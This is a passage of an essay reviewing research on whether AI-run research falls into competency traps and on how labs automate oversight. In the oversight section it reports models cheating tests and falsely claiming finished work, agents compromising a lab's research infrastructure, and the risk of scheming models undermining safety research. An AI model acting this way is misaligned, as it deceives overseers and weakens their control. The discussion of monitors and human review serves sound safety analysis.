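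Old evidence can delay an organization's switch to a better method even when its agents have no special preference for the old one. Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, simulated organizations of people and agents that choose among workflows and vary in how much past evidence they keep. In a stable setting, accumulating evidence raised the net value per task from 0.452 to 0.480 under one evaluation rule. When the ranking of the workflows reversed, the accumulated evidence delayed the switch. Suppose one workflow beats another by a point in each of 100 rounds, then loses by a point in every later round. An average over all rounds takes 101 more rounds to favor the new winner, while an average over the last eight rounds takes five. This delay in noticing the change would occur even if nobody improved with practice.

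In Wang's second simulation, two reviewers' public records can look identical whether the reviewers share an error or one has copied the other. Hiding their judgments from each other can stop the copying but doesn't remove a shared error. Ten copies of a model may share the same errors, so their agreement on an optimizer may provide little more evidence than one copy's recommendation.

*Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) models how an organization can lose its ability to explore. This ability, called adaptive capacity (z), ranges from 0 to 1. It grows through exploration (s) and decays without it. With Battu's illustrative numbers, z changes at a rate of 4sz²(1 − z) − (1 − s)z, and exploration falls with AI use (a) as s = 0.85 − 0.6a. Capacity settles at about 0.95 with no AI and about 0.71 when a is 0.5. When a exceeds 0.58, capacity declines toward zero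 from any starting level.

Low capacity does little harm to familiar work, but it makes switching to a distant method rarer, especially when the barrier between methods is high. Battu counts installed infrastructure as part of that barrier. In the model's formula, lowering capacity from 0.95 to 0.5 might make a switch about 2.6 times rarer at one barrier height and about 44 times rarer at a barrier four times as high.

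The damage can outlast the AI use that caused it, though in this example capacity recovers after AI use stops unless capacity has dropped below about 0.05. The collapse also depends on the assumptions that capacity is harder to rebuild when little of it is left and that AI replaces exploration. If AI instead helps people explore, capacity rises.

*Fading Memories* (Gerlach and Lange, 2026) raises a similar concern about maintaining machine-learning systems. As a system's training data age, it matches the world less well, so people have to repair it. Gerlach and Lange theorize that repeated cycles of use and repair can speed up an organization's loss of its own knowledge.

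### What the view predicts

If AI-run research is heading into a competency trap, several things should be true of it:

1. On the same problem, agents propose fewer kinds of method than people do, and extra copies of the same model add little variety.
2. The narrowing has a cost, so a broader search with the same computing budget finds methods that do better on held-out evaluations.
3. Agents stay with an approach after it has stopped working. There is an early hint of this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), where agents in pilot runs committed to an approach so quickly that the researchers introduced a 48-hour exploration period.
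4. Mixing different models, slowing the spread of findings or bringing in outside researchers improves the best result that the group finds.
5. A new model favors much the same methods as its predecessor, even without access to the old notes and code.
6. Some method that agents tried and rejected overtakes the current one after somebody gives it equal tuning and equally good code. Narrow search could produce the other five results without any competency trap, but this one would show that lack of practice had hidden a better method.

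## The case that cheap experiments and better models prevent it

If a lab overlooks a better method because it has never practiced it, making practice cheaper should help. AI agents do that, and they can also work out why an experiment failed and try many methods at once. Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic come closest to arguing this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They ran the group of agents that outdid two human researchers at training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. They ask whether research needs taste, meaning a feel for which ideas will work, or "just diversity". They had expected many directions to fail in which they report the agents succeeded.

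### Practice at a fiftieth of the price

In the two-routine example, routine A yields 47.4 and the first use of B yields only 9.1. If the organization can learn B only by using it in place of A, switching loses about 171 in output, which the organization doesn't recover until round 29.

Suppose an agent can practice B in small trial runs. Each uses a fiftieth of a round's resources and produces nothing of value, but the agent learns as much from it as from a full use. Nine trial runs use 18% of one round's resources, which reduces A's output by about 8.5. The next full use of B then yields 50.0, and the organization has made up the lost output by its third full use of B. Somebody still has to set aside the 18%, because a chooser who looks only at the next payoff would never start the trials, but that is much easier to ask for than waiting 29 rounds.

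Trial runs also limit how much a lab can lose to a remaining trap. It might still miss modest improvements, but it would rarely miss a huge one. Without any practice, B needed a potential of about 522 before the chooser would switch. After five trial runs it needs about 126, and after 20 the chooser switches to any routine with more potential than A's 70.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption that a small run is as informative as a full one. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many training methods help only a little at small scale, or even do harm, and become more useful as compute grows. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each input, is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵.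 A noisy small trial could easily miss the smaller gain. Wen and colleagues found that approaches using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, mostly failed on their small models, but they think these approaches might work on more capable ones.

Suppose trial runs can supply only the first five uses' worth of practice with B, and the rest has to come from full-scale use. B's next full-scale use yields 37.5, and B does worse than A for four rounds before catching up. The total loss, including the trials, is about 28 instead of 171. The trials still avoid most of the loss, but a short-sighted chooser would again stay with A.

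A more serious reply is that cheap trials also speed up the choice between routines, which Levitt and March thought made traps more likely. A lab with 50 trial runs could give 50 methods one run each. B would score 9.1 against A's 47.4, and the lab would drop it along with every other method that starts slowly. If the lab gave ten runs each to five methods, including B, B would reach 50.0 on its tenth, but somebody would first have to choose those five. Cheap experiments protect a lab only if it runs enough of them on each method, so a research loop that discards a change after one poor run gets little protection.

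### Telling a bad idea from a bad setting

Some automated searches, such as evolutionary search, use only the score to decide which ideas to keep and alter. If a method scores badly because its gradients (the signals used to adjust the model) grow out of control, such a search might abandon the whole line of work. Wen and colleagues argue that an agent would instead find the cause in the training logs, change the settings and run the method again. They also found that agents without a fixed workflow tested an idea's main assumption quickly and with little compute before committing to full training.

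This could weaken the hot stove effect. In the earlier example, a routine yields 30 or 70 with equal odds, and half the learners drop it after a bad first result. Suppose bad settings cause every 30, and a learner recognizes this nine times out of ten and tries again with new settings, with the same odds on each retry. Only about one learner in 11 would then wrongly drop the routine.

Some failures are easier to spot in logs than others, though. Runaway gradients are obvious, but a good method that starts slowly can look much like a bad one, and slow starters are the methods that get overlooked in a competency trap. Agents have presumably also seen fewer logs from unusual methods, which would make problems with those methods harder to diagnose. The gradient example is hypothetical, and Wen and colleagues drew these lessons from development runs that they did not validate at full scale.

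Agents also record every failed attempt. Wen and colleagues think these records could keep later researchers from repeating failures and help train future agents. The records might also let agents build up practice with B over several attempts. But a record that lists B as a failure and omits how little it was tuned could make later agents less likely to try it again.

### Many approaches at once

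In March's simulation, nobody had a personal reason to keep an unusual belief, but a lab can assign an agent to an unpopular approach. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that giving each agent a different starting point, even a vague one, helped a lot.

Anthropic also suggests that the volume of ideas might make up for a lack of taste, so that agents "brute force" their way to findings. This can work only if the ideas differ. If an expert picks five ideas that each have a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 23%. With fifty ideas from agents, each with only a 1% chance, it is about 39% if the ideas succeed or fail independently. But if the fifty are really variations on five ideas, and all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, the chance falls to about 5%.

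Without assigned starting points, Anthropic's agents quickly settled on similar ideas. The variety of ideas therefore depended partly on the people who wrote the assignments, and a good method those people hadn't thought of might still have gone untried. Wen and colleagues' case for diversity is more persuasive as an argument against relying on human taste to reject ideas. They point out that an elegant method may do worse than simple self-distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs.

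Brute force also needs a score that a computer can calculate reliably. Anthropic deliberately chose a problem that had one, and expects the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. To detect a competency trap, a lab would also have to tune the competing methods equally well. Agents could do this for little money, but if a lab tells them to raise a score, they may spend most of their time tuning the method that already leads.

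### Agreement on a good method

Agents that keep proposing the same method may be right to do so. Levitt and March considered specialization an advantage when an organization settles on the procedure with the highest potential. A lab that kept giving equal time to methods it had good reason to reject would waste compute.

The agreement is stronger evidence if the agents reached it independently. Suppose ten evaluators compare two methods, each with an independent 60% chance of picking the better one, and nobody knows beforehand which is better. If all ten choose the same method, the odds that it is better are about 58 to 1. If the ten are copies that share one judgment, the odds are only 3 to 2.

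This defense is therefore strongest for methods that many separate groups have tuned and tested, such as widely used optimizers. It is weaker for a lab's private data filters or training code, because few people outside the lab have been able to practice the alternatives.

### Competition for first place

A lab that gets stuck may lose to one that doesn't. In March's competition model, each organization's performance is a random draw from a bell curve. The spread of an organization's curve matters more as it faces more rivals, and its average stops mattering when there are infinitely many. This is because the best of many rivals tends to score far above the average, and a consistent organization rarely scores that high.

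Suppose every rival averages 0, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. A steady lab averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.7, and a bold lab averages −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The table uses these invented numbers and takes the best rival's average score as the score to beat.

| Rivals | Best rival's average score | Steady lab's chance of beating it | Bold lab's chance of beating it |
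|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 76% | 37% |
| 10 | about 1.5 | 8% | 9% |
| 100 | about 2.5 | 0.2% | 2.3% |

March concluded that several independent projects may have a better chance of finishing first than one coordinated effort, even if their average result is worse. Weaker competitors have a reason to accept a lower average in return for more variable results, and stronger ones then have to do the same. March called this competitive pressure a powerful counterweight to the way experience drives out exploration.

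OpenAI's work on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, looks like an example. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said reasoning was a "very unpopular bet" when pretraining was working well and many people asked why the company should invest in anything else. Chen also said that OpenAI used more compute for exploration than for training its final models.

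Competition may then have spread the method. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments begun in 2024, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both speedups came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. Others credit coding agents for the second. If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI's success moved Anthropic toward the better method, but it took about a year.

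March's result gives less protection when there are few rivals, and only a handful of companies build the most capable models. In the table, the bold lab has almost no advantage even against ten rivals. The calculation also assumes the organizations' results are independent, but AI labs read the same papers and hire one another's researchers. A lab that mainly fears finishing last should reduce the spread of its results. March thought close cooperation and information sharing would also reduce spread, so agents that share every finding could make a lab more reliable but less likely to win.

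### What fast progress can hide

The simplest objection to the trap is that AI development has sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) records how well OpenAI's base models predict unseen code from the company's own codebase, measured by log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of the 13 models for METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) took the record as evidence that pretraining was still improving.

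Part of the jump could come from how OpenAI measured it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that the test set was small and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces, but doubts that the overall pattern is an artifact. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that the jump doesn't appear in two broader indexes of capability. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

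The same record shows that a lab can progress quickly while one of its main routines hardly improves. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining performance changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet Epoch AI's index of the best models' capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

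Success with reasoning may have led OpenAI to practice pretraining less. In the December 2025 interview, Chen said the company had spent the past half year "building that muscle of pre-training", and faster improvement followed within months. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), however, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the slow period was a technical failure and involved no competency trap.

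Progress can also depend on what labs choose to train models to do. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures. The exception used WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests the difference may arise because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions.

The acceleration is good evidence against a trap severe enough to stop progress. A milder trap could still exist during rapid improvement, because practice improves inferior routines too. Routine A's yield rises from 6.4 on its first use to 47.4 on its 21st, even though routine B has more potential throughout.

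The usual way of measuring progress would not reveal this. Davidson thinks AI companies probably estimate algorithmic gains by asking how much compute last year's algorithms would need to match this year's model. If the old algorithms would need 10²⁶ operations and the new ones used 3 × 10²⁵, the gain is about threefold. A method that nobody developed doesn't enter the calculation, even if the same effort would have made it five times as efficient.

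## The case that oversight is the routine most at risk, and the labs' answer

A lab that falls behind in capability will eventually see it in a benchmark or a rival's product. It gets much weaker signals about oversight, meaning the checking, approving and stopping of AI work by people, or by tools that people answer for. A competency trap in oversight could therefore be especially hard to notice. The argument that labs are heading for one runs as follows:

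1. Labs first automate work that gives fast, clear feedback, and agents improve fastest at it.
2. Oversight gives slow and rare feedback, because a check that finds nothing looks the same whether or not it works.
3. When a lab reduces human checking, usually nothing visibly goes wrong, so the lab reduces it again.
4. People lose the practice that would make them good at checking.
5. Restoring the old checks then costs more than keeping the new ones.

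A lab that concludes a check was unnecessary after a few uneventful months is engaging in superstitious learning, because it may just have been lucky. The lab is in a competency trap only if human checking, with enough practice, would work better than whatever replaced it.

### Why safety work gets less feedback

In capability research, a lab can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model would do serious harm if it had the chance, but nobody can safely test this directly. They use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how much these reveal. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI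 Security Institute, call such judgments "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". These tasks lack clear criteria for success, and people are systematically bad at judging them.

Even failures that researchers can measure may be slow to study. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents try to fix ten problems in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods reduced all ten, but each method involved only about 30 minutes of training. Some failures may appear only when a model works for days. An agent could fit at most 96 half-hour training runs into the study's 48-hour limit, but a three-day trial would exceed it. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

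### Why removing a check looks like success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents make 1,000 changes a month to a lab's training code, and one change in 10,000 contains a dangerous flaw. A perfect reviewer would find no dangerous flaws in about 90% of months, and a reviewer who approved everything unread would never find any. A single month with no flaws found is therefore hardly evidence of which kind of reviewer the lab has.

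Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the flaws they see. The lab has them read half the changes in the first month, a quarter in the second, and none in the third. The expected number of missed flaws rises fivefold, from 0.02 a month with full review to 0.1 with none. Yet the lab has about a 79% chance of getting through all three months without missing a flaw. If flaws take time to cause damage, its record will look even better.

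OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's existing pre-deployment tests missed new kinds of failure in a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw the failures when they began limited use of the model. OpenAI then paused access and built new tests.

A lab can test its reviewers without waiting for real failures, though. If it plants 20 known flaws, a reviewer who catches 80% of flaws will find about 16, and one who approves everything will find none. This weakens the claim that oversight has to go without feedback, although people can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of.

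### How people lose the skill of checking

The classic account of this loss comes from factories and aircraft. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails, two tasks they are badly placed to do.

Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators also stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them write down its readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer is used because it decides faster and takes more into account than operators can, they also can't check each decision as it happens.

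Taking over is harder still, because skills decline without use and people learn how a plant behaves only by controlling it and seeing the results. Operators also usually have to take over when something is wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. AI labs may be in a similar position, since their senior researchers learned by writing code and running experiments themselves, while newcomers may mostly supervise agents.

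The learning curve from the two-routine example shows how the old checks could become hard to restore. Suppose a reviewer who has studied n flawed changes catches a share n/(n + 10) of later flaws. After 90 such changes, the reviewer catches 90%. If a long break leaves only five changes' worth of practice, the share drops to 33%. To match an automated check that catches 60%, the reviewer must then study ten more flawed changes. If one change in 10,000 is flawed, that means reading about 100,000 changes, unless somebody plants flaws for practice.

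This argument is open to doubt, because when flaws are that rare, reviewing alone would never have made anyone good at catching them. The operators Bainbridge described had learned by running the plant. If researchers likewise learn to spot bad research mainly by doing research, handing the experiments to AI could damage oversight more than handing over the reviews.

Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. Training should teach general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. The most successful systems may need the most training, since operators rarely have to step in. A lab could have researchers run some experiments without agents, but this will seem more wasteful as its agents improve.

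### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

Skilled reviewers may also face errors that are unusually hard to spot. Bowkis and colleagues expect this even if the agents are not deliberately sabotaging the research. Training an agent on human approval discourages the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Agents also make mistakes that a person rarely would. For instance, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the file's purpose to the model being tested, and reviewers might not think to check for that.

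In physics, later experiments often expose a mistake, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead a lab to deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the error.

Individual papers can be sound and still add up to a bad assessment. Suppose a lab starts with even odds that its next model is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a hidden goal, and ten papers each double the odds that it isn't. If the papers are independent, the estimated risk falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and provide no evidence if it is wrong, the risk is about 5%, or about fifty times higher. Bowkis and colleagues think agents' shared weights and training data will make such hidden connections more common.

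Bowkis and colleagues also cite errors in current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. These figures don't measure how often reviewers miss such errors, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many are still relatively easy to catch. Their prediction is about harder work that people are less able to judge.

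### The labs' reasons for automating checks

The labs can reply that much of the human checking they are replacing was poor. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these requests cause "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, an automated classifier checks the agent's actions instead.

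Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Anthropic also tested 1,053 paid testers by replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more than the classifier alone. The share that testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, much as Bainbridge would have expected.

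For routine commands, this is good evidence against a competency trap, because the classifier is better than the human checking it replaced. It is weaker evidence about what human review could achieve, because the testers worked in an artificial environment and had no special training in spotting dangerous commands. Nobody compared the classifier with trained reviewers who saw only a few important requests. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, though a plan may give them more to disagree with than a command does. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

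Another reason to automate oversight is that there can be too much work for people to check. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods, and an automated monitor had to approve the code for each one before it ran. A person who spent an hour reviewing each method would need 40 working weeks. The agents also had to write a short paper on each method before seeing any results, so that people could understand what the agents had tried and couldn't be misled by an explanation invented afterwards.

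OpenAI's monitoring covers even more. According to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, it generates, and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it covers.

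This arrangement avoids some of the problems Bainbridge described. Nobody has to watch a quiet screen, and staff who are unsure what they are seeing should stop the work. But they still need enough skill to recognize a false alarm, and somebody has to notice if the detectors stop working.

The labs also point out that people still make the larger decisions, such as whether to deploy a system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods that do well on them, and people refine the results. Designing the benchmarks would give people practice at thinking about how models fail. But Bowkis and colleagues expect that agents will eventually propose the metrics too, and a hidden flaw in a metric would affect all later research that used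 it.

OpenAI has already shown that a lab can put stronger controls back. In July 2026, it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing, so the disruption was smaller than it first appeared. This counts against the idea that restoring controls is too disruptive for a lab. However, OpenAI acted only after a visible incident, and the controls it added were mostly automated, so the episode provides little evidence about whether a lab could rebuild human skill.

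### When alignment research can safely be automated

Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, offers the most detailed case for going ahead. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, wants AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This has three conditions:

1. People can evaluate the research well enough, including the parts that they can't test by experiment or check with formal methods such as mathematical proof.
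2. The AIs are not scheming to undermine the research, or people can get safe, expert-level work from them even if they are.
3. Labs provide enough time, data, staff and computing.

Some kinds of research are harder to evaluate than others. Some work only has to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. Most experimental science also requires people to interpret results, which they have a good record of doing. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or overall safety strategy, people rely almost entirely on thinking and arguing, and disagreements can last indefinitely.

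Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental alignment research first and use it to improve the tools for judging the rest. For example, automated researchers could run many experiments on how to detect scheming, or on whether a debate between two AIs helps a human judge. Labs also have commercial reasons to solve evaluation problems, because the same problems slow capability research.

Carlsmith suggests that experts might evaluate the work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem, without approving every step. This saves time, but it puts them in much the same position as Bainbridge's operators, who had to watch a system they no longer controlled.

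### Disagreements of fact and of acceptable risk

The main factual dispute is over how much alignment research can achieve through experiments. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that labs can build an expert-level alignment researcher without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Bowkis and colleagues think every new generation of models needs an overall safety assessment, which depends on judgments that people make badly. Carlsmith agrees that such an assessment is partly conceptual, so the two sides differ mainly over how much hard judgment it requires.

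Chen and colleagues' results do not settle this. The team chose failures that benchmarks can measure, partly because Bowkis and colleagues had said the danger lay in work without such measures. Chen and colleagues also warn that agents have nothing to optimize against when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

Experiments could narrow the dispute. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts and agents research problems that experts solved too recently for the answers to be in the agents' training data. Researchers could then see which ways of dividing and reviewing the work led to correct conclusions. The alignment researchers interviewed for Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* know of no public benchmark that tests whether a model can be trusted to do safety research independently.

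OpenAI admits it can't assume safety will keep pace with capability, and promises to slow down or stop if the risk becomes unacceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats a full safety case (a rigorous argument based on evidence) as an aspiration. Kahn reports that Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, has called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and mandatory safety rules.

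Suppose everyone agreed that each new generation had a 2% chance of passing its safety assessment while being dangerous. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 18%. Someone who thinks rivals will build the same systems with weaker checks might accept that risk. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, told Transformer that if progress speeds up, "you don't have better options". Carlsmith also favors automating alignment research but thinks restraint on capabilities is extremely important, because even good automated researchers may need more time than a race would allow.

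## Do AI researchers search more narrowly than people?

If AI-run research is heading into a competency trap, agents should propose fewer kinds of method than people do on the same problem. Studies from 2026 mostly find this narrowing in research ideas. The results for data analysis are mixed, and one coding agent explored at least as widely as teams of human researchers.

### Measuring the breadth of a set of ideas

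Rating ideas one at a time can't show whether AI researchers search more narrowly than people. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that a thousand ideas could each look new compared with the literature and still follow a handful of templates.

Embeddings are one way to measure the breadth of a whole set of ideas. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and the cosine distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows. If three ideas have arrows at 0°, 20° and 40°, the distances between pairs are 0.06, 0.06 and 0.23, which average 0.12. If the arrows are at 0°, 45° and 90°, the average is 0.53, so this set is broader. Real embeddings work the same way but can have thousands of dimensions.

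The average can mislead, though. Suppose a set of ten ideas consists of five copies each of two unrelated ideas. Of the 45 pairs, 25 have a distance of 1 and the rest have a distance of 0, so the average is 0.56. Ten ideas that all differ moderately from one another could get the same score.

Sorting ideas into kinds and calculating their Shannon entropy avoids this problem. Normalized entropy is 1 if the ideas are spread evenly over every kind and 0 if they are all of one kind. If there are seven kinds, and half the ideas are of one kind while the rest are spread evenly over the other six, the normalized entropy is 0.82.

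### Ideas for new research

Tang and Yang applied the distance measure to 219,655 AI-generated ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. In each run, a model started with the titles and abstracts of five related papers and produced an idea by following the steps set by one of five agent frameworks. The simplest framework sent the model a single request. Others had the model critique its own drafts, staged a discussion between a "postdoc" and a "PhD student", or held a tournament between competing hypotheses. The instructions in all five called for novel ideas, and four frameworks let the model search for more papers.

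The table compares these ideas with human papers. For distance between ideas, the human papers are the five starting papers. For the other measures, they are later papers that cite at least one of those five.

| Measure | AI ideas, all models | Human papers | GPT-5.4's ideas | Human papers compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 | 0.518 | 0.585 |
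| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 | 0.289 | 0.411 |
| Share of next year's frontier keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% | 7.3% | 14.2% |
| Estimated citation impact | 0.387 | 0.492 | 0.472 | 0.464 |

Frontier keywords are the 10% of keywords that appear most often in a field's papers the following year. Tang and Yang estimated the impact of an AI idea from the citations of the 20 human-written papers most similar to it. This estimate is weak, since the same method predicted the citations of real papers with a rank correlation of only 0.155.

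Four of the five models were small open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which Tang and Yang could afford for only 2,400 of the 232,800 runs, all with starting papers from 2022. GPT-5.4's ideas matched human papers on estimated impact, but they were even more similar to each other and to the starting papers than the small models' ideas were. So the narrowness doesn't seem to come only from using weak models.

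AI ideas were closer together than human papers in 11 of the 12 fields, all except mathematics. One framework, Agent Laboratory, told the model to make each output "very different" from its last one, but its ideas were still closer to one another than those of any other framework, though they were almost as far from the starting papers as later human work was (0.382 against 0.410).

Some of the gap may come from how Tang and Yang made the comparison. A later human paper counted if it cited any of the five starting papers, even in passing, so some may have been about something else. An idea that blends five papers lies somewhere among them, so a set of blends will tend to be closer together than the original papers, whoever writes the blends.

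Only 10.5% of the AI ideas had a research question that was missing from the five starting papers, but 90.4% had a method that was missing from them. Because a competency trap is about methods, the second figure is some evidence against one, but a method missing from five papers can still be standard in the field.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, made a closer comparison, partly with newer models. They identified the four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of each set of earlier papers and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the human and AI ideas into seven kinds of research gap and seven kinds of method.

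The human ideas were spread more evenly across kinds of gap, with a normalized entropy of 0.93, compared with 0.55 to 0.76 for the models. They were also spread more evenly across kinds of method, at 0.92 compared with 0.72 to 0.88. Connecting separate lines of work motivated between 47% and 64% of each model's ideas, but only 12% of the human ones. Longer reasoning raised that share in both models on which Chen, Zhao and Cohan tested it. In one of them, Qwen3-8B, it rose from 50% to 71%.

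In a further analysis of two models, about 9% of human ideas centered on replacing part of an existing method, compared with 1% of the models' ideas. A lab in a competency trap needs to replace a method, and agents that mostly combine existing methods may be slow to suggest that. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the human ideas had survived experiments and peer review, while each model answered once.

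### Methods that agents build and test

Running experiments might push an agent away from its first idea. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took the code for five prominent machine-learning papers from 2025 and removed the new method from each. Agents then had to invent a method that beat the older ones still in the code. The main agent used GPT-5 and had 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It succeeded in one of 15 runs.

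One task was continual learning, in which a model must learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The agent produced methods called SACL, CoSiLoRA, ELoRA and RS-LoRA. All four added small trainable parts, called adapters, to the model and penalized changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Garikaparthi and colleagues then examined more than 20 runs on this task and found the same approach in every one.

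The other tasks were similar. Every method for matching images with text worked by making the model's predictions more confident, and four of the five methods for explaining time-series predictions were variants of one existing technique. Garikaparthi and colleagues think that the older methods in the code often influenced the agents' choices.

These results don't show that agents search more narrowly than people, because nobody gave 20 human teams the same code and deadline. Part of the template was also sensible, since the human method removed from the continual-learning task used adapters too.

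Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, seem to have found the opposite. They gave agents ten past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best prediction model. The agents' solutions differed more from the public human solutions than medal winners' solutions did, but the agents scored lower, and their solutions became less novel as a run went on.

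Agents can differ from people and still resemble one another. If 20 runs all use a template that no person has tried, each run is novel compared with human work, but the set is narrow. Chen, Zhao and Cohan found a mild version of this. When two different models started from the same papers, their ideas had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to each other, but only 0.72 and 0.78 to the human idea.

### Choices in analyzing data

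The best evidence that agents can match people's breadth comes from social science. In an earlier study, 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave this task to two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. They ran each agent 20 times and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams.

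Claude Code produced 1,058 statistical models, Codex produced 359 and the human teams produced 342. To see how varied these were, Alizadeh and colleagues recorded up to 174 decisions for each model, such as which countries it included and which controls it used. The similarity of two models is the number of decisions they share divided by the number that appear in either. If two models each involve ten decisions and share seven, their similarity is 7/13, or 0.54.

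The typical similarity among analyses was about 0.45 for both the human teams and Claude Code, and 0.70 for Codex. Claude Code produced three times as many analyses as the human teams, and they were about as varied. Codex matched the human teams only in the number of models, and its models were much more alike, although Alizadeh and colleagues say that it matched human diversity too.

Both agents chose countries more narrowly than people did. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, compared with 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's. Half of Claude Code's runs, but only a quarter of the human teams, used the same 13 countries as an earlier paper.

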